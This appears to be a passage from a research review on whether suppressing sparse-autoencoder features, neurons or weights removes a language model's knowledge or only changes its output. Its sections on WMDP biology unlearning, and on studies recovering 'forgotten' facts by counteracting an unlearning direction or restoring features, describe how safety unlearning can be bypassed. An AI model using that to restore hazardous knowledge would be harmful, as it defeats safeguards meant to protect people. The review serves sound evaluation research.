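All of these features come from one middle layer, where Arad and colleagues found low scores for both roles. Output features in later layers are closer to the logits, so their effects may be more stable. Hoang and colleagues also used at most 64 prompts per feature, and many features had too few effects to classify.

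A French feature could belong to either group. If it lowers or raises the scores of all French words, its effect should be fairly stable, but if it helps the model express the next idea in French, the effect will depend on the idea. In the second case, researchers who suppressed the feature while the model continued French news items would learn little about what the same suppression does when the model reads a contract or answers a question about a poem. To support a general claim about comprehension, they would need to test several kinds of text and question.

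### Good detectors that make poor controls

An informal case study posted on a forum in 2026 tested whether SAE features that detect personality traits also control them. Its author fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on conversations whose system prompts contained five trait scores, such as 0.90 for neuroticism, and whose replies expressed the matching personality. Some features had correlations of around 0.9 with a trait's score, but steering them hardly changed the model's behaviour.

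The author then built a steering vector from contrasting prompts, which did change the model's personality, and listed the 32 SAE features that contributed most to it. None of the features that detected the number were on the list, but 11 of the features that distinguished anxious from calm language were. The features that tracked the instruction were therefore separate from those associated with carrying it out. For another behaviour, however, the features that detected it and those that controlled it overlapped substantially.

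The overlap of 11 is less impressive than it looks because the steering vector and the language features both came from comparing high- and low-neuroticism prompts, which made some overlap likely. In 90 sampled replies, the requested level of neuroticism was uncorrelated with the level the model expressed. If the requested level didn't influence the replies, it is unsurprising that the features detecting it didn't either.

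Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* found far less overlap in a larger comparison, which broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The feature named after the concept was among the 20 largest components at most 0.4% of the time. A direction that changes what a model does is therefore usually not built from the features a researcher would pick by name.

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied a parallel case in diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise in many small steps. They used SAE features to locate an object, such as a horse, in the picture and to remove it. The active features outlined the object precisely as the picture took shape.

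Suppressing the same features with negative values often did remove the object. With three SAE methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier no longer recognised the object in 78 to 95% of the pictures. But 43 to 57% of the pictures had visible defects, such as grey blobs, compared with 2% when nothing was suppressed. At typical strengths, the edited vectors were often far longer than any the model normally produces.

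Cassano and colleagues got much cleaner pictures by using the features only as detectors. Wherever the features detected a horse, they replaced the model's activity with activity from another part of the same picture. The defect rate fell to between 16 and 23%, and the object still disappeared in 85 to 94% of cases. Deng and colleagues similarly used language features only to switch on a separate steering vector.

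The classifier counted a picture as a success if the horse was gone or if the picture was ruined. Similarly, a low score for French can mean that the text is either fluent English or gibberish.

### When suppression changes what a model takes in

The examples so far mostly concern output. In a few experiments, suppressing or amplifying a feature seems to have changed how the model interpreted its input.

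*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in computer code. It is active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function input, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set the feature to a large positive value, the model wrote an error message for an error that did not exist.

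They then gave the model faulty code and set the feature to a large negative value. The model predicted the result the code would have produced without the bug. When they added a prompt marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly. The obvious interpretation is that suppression stopped the model from detecting the error, which would be a change in what it understood.

An output bias could explain the first of these results equally well. If the model still detects the bug but suppression makes error messages less likely, the next most likely output is probably what the code would return without the bug, since the rest of the function makes the intention obvious. The rewritten code is harder to explain this way, because the model wasn't choosing between a result and an error message. But models often correct obvious typos when they copy text, and Templeton and colleagues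 call the rewriting "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

One could separate the two explanations by asking the model whether the code contains a bug and having it answer with a letter. The published demonstration does not include this test, and it consists of a few examples without success rates. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, adds that the feature may do other things when weakly active, in which case ablating it would also harm unrelated abilities.

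Another feature in the same model responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. When Templeton and colleagues activated it on code that did something else, the model behaved as if the code performed addition. The experiment amplified a feature instead of suppressing one, but it is a clearer case of a changed interpretation, because the model would have had to do a different calculation to give its answer.

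The best evidence comes from a classifier that writes no text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by using either profession or gender, and it mostly learned to use gender.

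The researchers identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions and judged by hand that 55 of them, many concerning gender, had nothing to do with profession. They suppressed all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this test, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

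| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features suppressed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Suppressed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, nothing suppressed | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Suppression changed the classifier's predictions from biographies. A bias against particular words can't explain this, because the classifier doesn't generate text. Later work got similar results. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the choice of features and used the procedure to test SAE quality. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reached comparable accuracy on the same biographies with a different way of ranking features.

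The result doesn't prove that the model had lost all information about gender. The fall in the classifier's reliance on gender shows that the information no longer affected its decision, but a new classifier trained to recognise gender might still have found it. Retraining makes it less likely that the information was merely cut off from the decision, because the classifier hardly used gender even though gender again predicted the right answer perfectly in the retraining data. However, profession also predicted it perfectly, so the classifier could learn the task without using any gender information that remained.

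Some of the suppressed features promote female-associated language in biographies of women, so they are output features when judged by their effect on text. But the classifier could also use them to tell men from women, which shows that a feature that promotes certain words can also carry information about what the model has read. Suppressing a feature that promotes French words might therefore also impair comprehension.

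### Why the choice of feature matters so much

The gender result rules out the general claim that suppressing SAE features affects only what a model writes. It doesn't contradict the claim about French, because gender and French features may have different roles. But the French study's broader conclusion that SAE interventions are shallow needs evidence from features chosen for their role in reading.

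The usual way of choosing features makes comprehension more likely to survive suppression. An experimenter who tries several French features and reports the one whose suppression most reliably stops the model from producing French is choosing a feature for its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues' results suggest that such a feature will tend to be in a late layer and respond only weakly to particular input words. Comprehension could then survive in every published case, even if suppressing an early French feature would badly damage the model's understanding of French. The French study's abstract doesn't explain how the researchers chose their feature.

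Another experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests a fairer comparison. They traced how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs in phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry that information past the intervening clause, and features near the end of this chain promote the matching verb form. Removing only a few of these features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the SAE's reconstruction error left in place.

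If French works in a similar way, suppressing the features at the end of the chain should stop the model from writing French but not from reading it, while suppressing the detectors at the start should impair both. An experimenter could score French features for both roles and choose groups of input and output features with similar activity. They could then suppress each group at every token of a French passage and ask the model questions about the passage in English. If the model still understood the passage with even the strongest input features suppressed, that would be strong evidence that suppression spares understanding.

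## Suppressing features for factual knowledge and skills

The French study presents its result as evidence that SAE interventions in general bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. If so, suppressing biology features should leave a model's knowledge of biology intact. Experiments on unlearning (any method meant to make a trained model lose specific knowledge) seem at first to contradict this. Suppressing biology features can lower a model's score on multiple-choice biology questions nearly to chance, even though the model only has to answer with a letter.

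### Biology questions and negative clamping

Farrell and colleagues suppressed biology features in two small Gemma models and tested them on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that people could misuse. They kept only questions that a model got right under all 24 orderings of the options. This filter removes lucky guesses, but a model can also pass it by using cues in the options, such as their length. The longest option is correct in 42% of the benchmark's questions. When the prompt contained only the options, the older model still got 39 of the 172 questions kept for it right under all 24 orderings.

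In the earlier example about bats, clamping an evolution feature to a strongly negative value changed the answer, but setting it to zero didn't, so the answer evidently didn't depend on what the SAE attributes to that feature.

The negative clamp may have worked for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. On this prompt, the feature was active mainly on the text of option A, the right answer, so the clamp added a large foreign vector to that option's tokens and left the other three options mostly unchanged. The model may have rejected A because the clamp garbled its representation of that option, even if its knowledge of bats and bacteria was intact.

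With the feature clamped, the model got this question wrong in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options and right in 5. Across other features and prompts, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24. A model that guesses at random should be right about 6 times, and one that always answers "A" is right exactly 6 times, because the correct option comes first in 6 of the orderings. But a guessing model would get all 24 wrong only about once in 1,000 tries ($0.75^{24} \approx 0.001$), so a model that does this is probably avoiding the right option or consistently preferring a wrong one. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge and exchanging it for something else, and say it isn't clear which is easier.

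Clamping the single evolution feature did not lower accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions until the clamp value went below −30. Unlearning more topics took more features and did more damage. In the newer model, clamping 10 features at layer 3 worked better than clamping 20 or 50. At similar biology scores, the clamped model did worse on unrelated questions than a model treated with RMU, a method that changes the weights. However, the clamped model's loss on ordinary web text rose less.

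### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Two methods from 2025 try to reduce the side effects by intervening more selectively. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which first decides whether a whole prompt is about the unwanted topic. For a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens, it computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active}}{T}$$

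The method selects features that are much more active on biology papers than on Wikipedia text. If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, it clamps all of these features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. For biology, the researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the Wikipedia texts fell below it.

In *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) instead required a feature to be somewhat more active before the clamp switched on. Their "Clamp Prime" method clamps the biology features themselves, while "Refusal Clamp" uses them only as triggers and clamps a different feature, which an automatic labelling tool associates with refusing requests.

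| Study and questions | Method | Biology accuracy | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues, 522 questions the model always got right | none | 100% | 100% |
| | Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| | Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues, all 1,273 questions | none | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
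| | Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| | Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The two halves of the table are not comparable, because the studies used different questions and different versions of Gemma 2 2B. In both studies, the best method lowered biology accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing.

Refusal Clamp lowered the biology score the most, without directly changing any biology feature. It set the refusal feature to −500, which, if anything, should make the model less likely to refuse. So an intervention can bring the score close to guessing without removing any information about biology from the model's activity. When Khoriaty and colleagues asked this model a biology question that it had to answer in text, it wrote gibberish, and so did the RMU model.

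Farrell and colleagues' test only partly fits this account, because random directions worked about as well as the biology directions in only one of their two models. Perhaps any sufficiently disruptive direction works, and some directions are more disruptive than others.

Researchers are still developing conditional methods. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a detector that recognises text on a topic the model should have forgotten. The detector uses the SAE features active while the model writes, including their highest activations in the first 64 tokens.

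### Three readings of a lower score

Suppressing a feature can lower a model's biology score by removing the knowledge, by blocking access to knowledge the model still has while the suppression is active, or by disrupting the model so much that it answers badly regardless of its knowledge.

The suppression methods above leave the weights unchanged, so none of them deletes the stored knowledge. This is especially clear for conditional methods, which do nothing unless the prompt is on the target topic. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) also notes that research on unlearning has shown that suppressed behaviour can be recovered. It is therefore still unclear whether these methods make the knowledge inaccessible or disrupt the model.

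A rough calculation suggests that disturbance is at least part of the explanation. Farrell and colleagues' older model could answer 39 of its 172 questions, or 23%, from the options alone. A model that lost its knowledge of biology but kept this ability, and guessed on the remaining questions, should score about $0.23 + 0.77 \times 0.25 \approx 42\%$. The score with Dynamic SAE Guardrails was 30%, so the edit seems to have damaged more than the recall of facts. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and picking out the right option without the question may itself take some biology.

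The high scores on unrelated questions don't rule this out. A conditional clamp is mostly off when the model answers a history question, so a good history score shows that the detector works, but not what the clamp does when it is on. The unrelated subjects in the two studies' tables were history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Neither table includes harmless biology.

Forcing the clamp on during history questions would be a better control. If the history score collapsed, the clamp would be disrupting the model's ability to answer questions in general. An experimenter could also give the model a biology passage that contains the answer. If the model has only lost access to what it learned in training, it should still find the answer there, just as a model with intact French comprehension can answer questions about a French text. The biology scores come from questions without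 such a passage, so they test recall and reading together.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested free-form answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 2B on news articles and another on books, then tried to suppress part of what each had learned.

| Score | News, before | News, suppressed | Books, before | Books, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the targeted texts | 29.5 | 0.4 | 33.9 | 1.8 |
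| Reproducing the targeted texts | 21.2 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| Answering questions about other texts | 26.8 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 37.1 |

The suppressed models could answer almost no questions about the targeted texts, but they kept more than half of their score for reproducing them. This is roughly the opposite of the French result, in which the model could answer questions but not write. But any continuation of a news story shares some words with the original, so the reproduction score may already have been close to its minimum. A model that had never read the articles should get some answers partly right by guessing sensibly. A score of 0.4 therefore suggests that many of the answers were empty or garbled, which would again be a sign of disturbance.

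According to *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), tests of a model's output cannot verify whether an unlearning method has deleted features or merely suppressed them. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used SAE features to look inside models. Some features are active when a model encounters a person or thing it knows, and others when it encounters one it doesn't. After unlearning by a common method that changes the weights, the "known" features were less active, but the "unknown" features had not become more active as they should have. The researchers infer that the models still recognised what they were supposed to have forgotten. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about weight changes from the behaviour of individual neurons.

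### Harry Potter at three depths

An informal course project posted on a forum compared suppression at different depths. Its author looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to Harry Potter and zero-ablated one at a time, in layer 3, 20 or 25. The model then continued passages that hinted at the books, and GPT-4 rated how much familiarity with the series each continuation showed. The author rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

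| Suppressed feature | Familiarity with Harry Potter | Loss on web text | Loss on computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.177 | 2.44 | 1.10 |
| layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 1.42 |
| layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 1.37 |
| layer 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

Familiarity fell by about 95% at every depth. By layer 25, the last layer, the model has already recalled whatever it will about Harry Potter, so suppression there can only change which words it writes. Suppression at layer 3 gave almost the same score, so the familiarity test apparently cannot distinguish a model that fails to recall the books from one that recalls them and writes about something else.

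The loss on computer code rose by about 0.3 at all three depths, which suggests a more basic problem. A Harry Potter feature should almost never be active on code, so suppressing it should barely change that loss. The most likely explanation is that the project replaced the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction instead of subtracting the feature from the original vector. The reconstruction error would then affect the loss on every text. Farrell and colleagues found that swapping in a reconstruction raised the loss of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B by 0.89, with no feature suppressed.

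The error could also account for much of the fall in familiarity, particularly since the unmodified model scored only 0.177. That would explain why zero ablation of a single feature seemed to have such a large effect here when it had none on the bat question. The project compared the suppressed models only with the unmodified one. Separating the effect of the error from that of the suppression would have required a comparison with a model that had the SAE attached and every feature left on.

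### Why a fact may be harder to isolate than a language

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, tried to remove much narrower knowledge. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget some of the authors and remember the rest.

Standard SAE features were poorly suited to this. The top five features for an author were, on average, only 1.9 times as active on text about that author as on background text. Suppressing such features damaged the model's other knowledge almost as much as its knowledge of the author.

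Zehavi and colleagues attribute this partly to how SAEs learn. In a simplified model, they treat the vector at a token as a sum of parts, one for each concept. If $E_j$ is the average squared length of concept $j$'s part and $C_j$ is the share of it that the SAE captures, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

The SAE's loss falls most when it captures concepts with a large $E_j$. In a Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times the energy (average squared length) of the three strongest directions left in the text about the targeted authors after the researchers removed the background. At that ratio, capturing one more percent of the background lowers the loss by 3.29 units, while capturing everything specific to the authors lowers it by 1. The ratio is only a rough guide, because what is left after removing the background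 is not purely knowledge about the authors.

An SAE should learn a separate feature for a language much more easily than for a fact. The language of a text influences almost every word in it, so a French feature helps to reconstruct many tokens, while a feature for one obscure author helps with very few. The French study may therefore have had an unusually clean feature to suppress. When suppressing a fact damages much else, the SAE may have lacked a separate feature for that fact, in which case we can infer little from the damage about how the model stores facts.

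Zehavi and colleagues' own method, SCALPEL, trains the SAE to give similar codes to different texts about the same author and different codes to background text. This raised the average ratio to 24.5 and considerably reduced the side effects. They measured success mainly by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so the results don't show whether a model could still follow a passage about an author it had been made to forget. They state that SCALPEL filters the model's activity without erasing the stored trace.

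### Reasoning and mathematical notation

Skills are harder to test than facts, because a model usually demonstrates a skill by writing something. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They trained an SAE on the model's activity at layer 13 as it processed mathematics problems, then suppressed each of the three features with the highest total activation.

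Each suppression badly damaged the model's formal output. The model used much less LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas, and put its final answer in the required box in at most 10% of cases. Its output was also more repetitive and 107 to 454% longer. The model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" more often under one suppression and less often under the other two. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formal notation depend on overlapping features.

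Repetition could be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. A model that repeats itself may never reach a boxed answer, and repetitive filler lowers the number of formulas per 1,000 tokens. Suppressing features that are so active on all kinds of mathematical text might disrupt almost anything the model does. The changes are measured against the unmodified model, so suppressing other features with similar activity would help show whether these three have a special role in reasoning.

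The researchers did not test understanding separately from output. They counted formulas, boxes and certain words, and suppressed the features only while the model was writing its reasoning, after it had read the problem. To test understanding, they could have suppressed the features while the model read the problem, then asked it which quantity it had to find.

### Similes, metaphors and politeness

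In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to 145 linguistic phenomena, from the past tense to metaphor. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and 50 minimally changed versions without it. They set a few of these features to zero and had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon had become less prominent in the model's output. As a control, they did the same to random features from the same layer.

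| Phenomenon | Layer (0 to 31) | Less prominent after ablation | Less prominent after random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verbs | 18 | 48% | 40% |
| Causality | 22 | 40% | 36% |
| Simile | 26 | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness | 31 | 44% | 20% |

Only politeness shows a clear effect. A difference of 4 percentage points is two outputs in 50, and ablating the simile features worked slightly less well than ablating random ones. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is missing. Ablating up to four simile or politeness features in the same layer helped little, though features in other layers could still have compensated. The politeness feature is in the last layer, where suppression can only affect the choice of words.

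None of these scores measures understanding. The model could write fewer polite sentences and still recognise politeness. In one published example, Jing and colleagues suppressed a simile feature and asked the model for a sentence about love that used a simile. The model wrote a sentence without one. It may have lost the ability to write similes, but if the suppression also covered the prompt, the model may instead have failed to register the word "simile" in the request.

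The study's observations about metaphor are more relevant to understanding, but they involve no suppression. When the model processed a sentence that used fire as a metaphor for the sun, a fire feature was active at layer 6 and no sun feature was. By layer 15, the fire feature had weakened and a sun feature was active, although the word "sun" did not appear in the text. The model seems to have identified what the metaphor referred to. Suppressing the sun feature at layer 15 and asking the model what the sentence was about would test whether it needs that feature to understand the metaphor.

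### Mathematics, Python and Spanish

The forum post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares "specialist" features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. These features respond to one kind of text, such as arithmetic in symbols, arithmetic in words, Python code or Spanish. They mostly tracked the form of a text rather than its meaning. For example, "8−3" and "eight minus three" activated largely different specialist features.

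The post then zero-ablated the specialist features at four depths and recorded how often the model's completion changed. For mathematics, it counts an effect in 4 of 12 combinations of form and depth in GPT-2 and 2 of 12 in Gemma. For everything else, including Python, the counts are 3 of 32 in GPT-2 and 4 of 32 in Gemma. The strongest effect was in Spanish, at layer 37 of Gemma's 42 layers, where about 91% of completions changed (probably 11 of 12, since each language had 12 prompts).

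Suppression can change a completion without making it wrong. For example, completing the Spanish prompt "Madrid es la capital de" (Madrid is the capital of) with "Spain" instead of "España" would still be correct. The Spanish result could therefore be another case of suppression changing the output language. In mathematics, GPT-2 had failed every problem in the author's earlier tests, so suppression may just have replaced one wrong answer with another.

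The post reports only completions and does not test understanding separately. But its mathematics prompts would suit such a test well, because they pose the same problems in symbols and in words. An experimenter could suppress the feature for symbolic arithmetic and check both versions. If the model failed on "8−3" but could still subtract three from eight when asked in words, suppression would have impaired its handling of the notation without removing its ability to subtract.

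## Damage by other means: fine-tuning, neurons and attention heads

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* raises the question of whether interventions on neurons, and possibly fine-tuning, also change a model's output without changing its knowledge. This would be more surprising for fine-tuning, or further training, because it alters the model's weights and could in principle erase knowledge permanently.

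### Training a model to forget

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B the facts about TOFU's 200 invented authors, usually in one language, then trained the models to forget two of the authors. This second round rewarded the models for saying they didn't know and penalised the true answer. The researchers then asked about the two authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and used an automatic classifier to check whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

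The table shows the results for Qwen when the forgetting took place in English. Each row is a separate model, questioned in the language in which it learned the facts.

| Facts learned in | Score before unlearning | Score after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 |

The model that had learned the facts in Turkish could initially answer only 11% of the questions in English, but training it to forget in English still eliminated more than half of its correct answers in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues suggest that English and Turkish questions lead to the same internal representation of the facts, so interfering with one affects the other. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to answer "I don't know" whenever a question contained an author's name. Names usually look the same in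 English, German and Turkish but not in Russian or Chinese, which would fit the pattern in the table.

These models already had a gap between understanding and writing before unlearning. The Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 when it answered German questions in German. Telling it to answer the same questions in English raised the score by 61 points. It evidently understood the questions and knew the answers but couldn't express them in German.

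To find out where unlearning acts, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on a question in English with its activity on the translated question. Unlearning barely changed the similarity between languages in the early and middle layers. Most of the change was in the late layers, where the model turns its answer into words. In another analysis, however, the original and unlearned models' activity on Chinese questions was already clearly different by layer 10. The researchers caution that similar activity doesn't prove that a model is using the same facts.

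Their recovery experiment is stronger evidence. Unlearning shifted the model's activity in much the same direction for different authors, and the researchers estimated this direction from authors outside the test. Counteracting the shift while the model was running recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. For the model in the first row of the table, recovering half would mean going from 3 to about 48. A direction estimated only from English questions also restored answers in other languages, while random directions restored much less.

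The direction came from other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts, and the model must still have had them. The percentages are upper limits, though, because the researchers chose the intervention's strength using the forgotten questions themselves.

The researchers found the same pattern with two training objectives besides the one that teaches a model to say it doesn't know. With that objective alone, the direction could simply represent a learned refusal. Their conclusions apply to a small number of simple facts that the models had recently learned through fine-tuning. Knowledge from a model's original training may respond differently.

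### Changing earlier layers

If fine-tuning is shallow because it mostly changes late layers, restricting it to earlier layers might remove more knowledge. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026). They changed the weights of one layer at a time to make the model forget high-school chemistry but remember history and law. The training used English, Spanish and Portuguese, so the French scores show whether the forgetting spread to another language.

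| Layer changed, out of 32 | Chemistry in English | Chemistry in French | History and law in English | History and law in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 78% | 84% | 63% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 63% | 10% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 77% | 57% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 79% | 60% |
| 30 | 86% | 76% | 84% | 63% |

Changing layer 2 ruined the model's French answers on every subject, although the training had included no French. Changing layer 9 or 16 mainly affected chemistry, in both languages. This fits the evidence from activation patching that the middle layers process meaning in a form that many languages share.

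Li and colleagues argue that changes to the middle layers remove the knowledge rather than merely suppress the output. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the right answer from intermediate layers. For English chemistry questions, that probability fell from about 29% to 1.5% after a change to a middle layer but stayed at 29% after a change to layer 30.

There are reasons to doubt that the training removed the model's knowledge of chemistry. The questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten chemistry but could still answer in the right form should score about 25%. A score near zero suggests the model rarely gave a valid answer. The training method, RMU, also pushes the model's activity on chemistry questions towards a random vector, so the logit lens would fail to find the right answer even if the other 31 layers, whose weights had not changed, still stored the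 facts. Trying to recover the answers, as Xiang and colleagues did, would be a stricter test.

The failure at layer 30 is also weak evidence about where knowledge is stored. History and law scores stayed exactly the same in all seven languages tested, so the training may have hardly changed the model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the best layer left average chemistry accuracy at 16%, compared with about 1% in Llama.

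### Bringing back a forgotten category

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 unlearning methods in an image classifier rather than a language model. The classifier, ViT-B/16, sorts pictures into ten categories. The researchers made it forget one category, such as birds, and used an SAE to find the features specific to that category. They then moved those features in the unlearned model towards, and well past, their values in the original model on the same picture.

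Restoring the features brought accuracy on the forgotten category above 80% in at least one of the three layers tested for eight of the 12 methods. After training on random labels, for example, the model recognised no birds, but it recognised all of them once the features were restored. The clear exception was a method that resets whole layers, after which accuracy stayed at 0% in every layer. The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress information and that deleting it requires changes to the layers that hold it.

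However, the restored values came from the original model, which still recognised birds. The experiment therefore shows that the unlearned model's later layers could use the information when they received it, but not that the unlearned model still had it. Even a model retrained without any bird pictures went from 0% to over 99%. The researchers attribute this to what the model had learned about birds in its original training. Amplifying the features may also have supplied the answer. Xiang and colleagues' recovery experiment avoids this problem because they constructed the direction without using activity from the forgotten questions.

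Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that many unlearning methods only appear to succeed. After unlearning, a model's hidden features still separated the forgotten categories well but no longer matched the final classifier that used them. So fine-tuning can leave about as much of a model's knowledge intact as suppression does, and how much it removes depends on the method and the layers it changes.

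### Switching off the neurons of one language

A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network, so it is part of the model itself, unlike an SAE feature. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) used an entropy score to look for neurons that are active mainly on one or two languages. Andrylie and colleagues later adapted the score for SAE features, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses both versions, which select neurons and features by similar criteria.

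Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B, including 6,082 for French. They set one language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
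| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 |

The intervention was only moderately selective. Switching off the French neurons hurt Spanish answers almost as much as French ones, and switching off the Spanish neurons had nearly the same effect on French as switching off the French neurons.

Tang and colleagues write that switching off these neurons damages both understanding and generation. But they measured perplexity and the quality of free answers, and a poor answer could come from misreading the question or from writing badly. In their own example, the problem seems to lie in the writing. They asked the model in simplified Chinese to describe its feelings and the view from the top of Mount Everest. With the neurons for simplified Chinese switched off, it answered in a mixture of traditional Chinese and English. The answer was still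 about a climber who had reached the summit and felt excited, so the model had evidently understood much of the question.

The neurons were concentrated at both ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues infer that the early neurons help convert text into a shared representation and the late ones convert it back into words. Switching them all off at once cannot separate these two roles.

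Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, also found language neurons mostly in the first and last few layers. They held 2,000 of these neurons at values typical of one language, rather than switching them off, and let the model write without a prompt. The share of French texts rose from 0% to 90% in a small multilingual model, XGLM-564M, but only from 2% to 7% in Llama 2 7B. Like steering with a French feature, this shows that a small part of a network can influence the output language, but it doesn't test whether the model understands French without those neurons.

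*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes neurons towards the start of the network that move the model's activity from the input language to a shared representation from neurons towards the end that move it from there to the output language. Switching off the top 1,000 neurons in the first group made Llama 3 8B write gibberish in every language tested. Switching off the top 1,000 in the second group also produced gibberish on many questions, but the model sometimes answered coherently in a different language, such as English.

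Those cases are the closest parallel to the French feature among the neuron experiments. The model must have understood the question to answer it, yet it no longer answered in the expected language. But only a few answers were coherent among many failures, so the dissociation is much weaker than in the French study. No model showed the opposite result, writing the language well but being unable to read it. A model that writes gibberish has, as far as anyone can tell, lost both abilities.

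*Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes a similar fallback in Llama 3.1 8B. With the English and French neurons switched off, the model responded mainly in Russian and sometimes in Italian, Spanish or Arabic. Switching off the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons as well shifted it towards Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This suggests that when one language is blocked, the model uses the next most available one, as expected if the intervention changes the competition between possible outputs.

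The researchers also *activated* language neurons during reading tests, including Belebele and XNLI. Activating the neurons for the language of the test usually improved the results. This could mean that the neurons help with reading or, as with Wang and Koehn's strengthened features, that the intervention corrected a bias towards certain answers.

Neuroscience provides more direct evidence that language-specific parts affect how a model processes its input. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used models' internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to stories in English, Chinese or French. Damaging a small set of weights shared by all the languages made the predictions much worse for all three. Damaging the weights specific to one language had a smaller effect, mainly worsening the predictions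 for native speakers of that language.

These predictions depend on how a model represents a story, not on what it writes, so the damage cannot be only an output bias. But the models could still have understood French while representing it less like a French speaker's brain does. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that language-specific parts matter only for writing, but it doesn't show that a model needs them to read.

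### Why aphasia matters here

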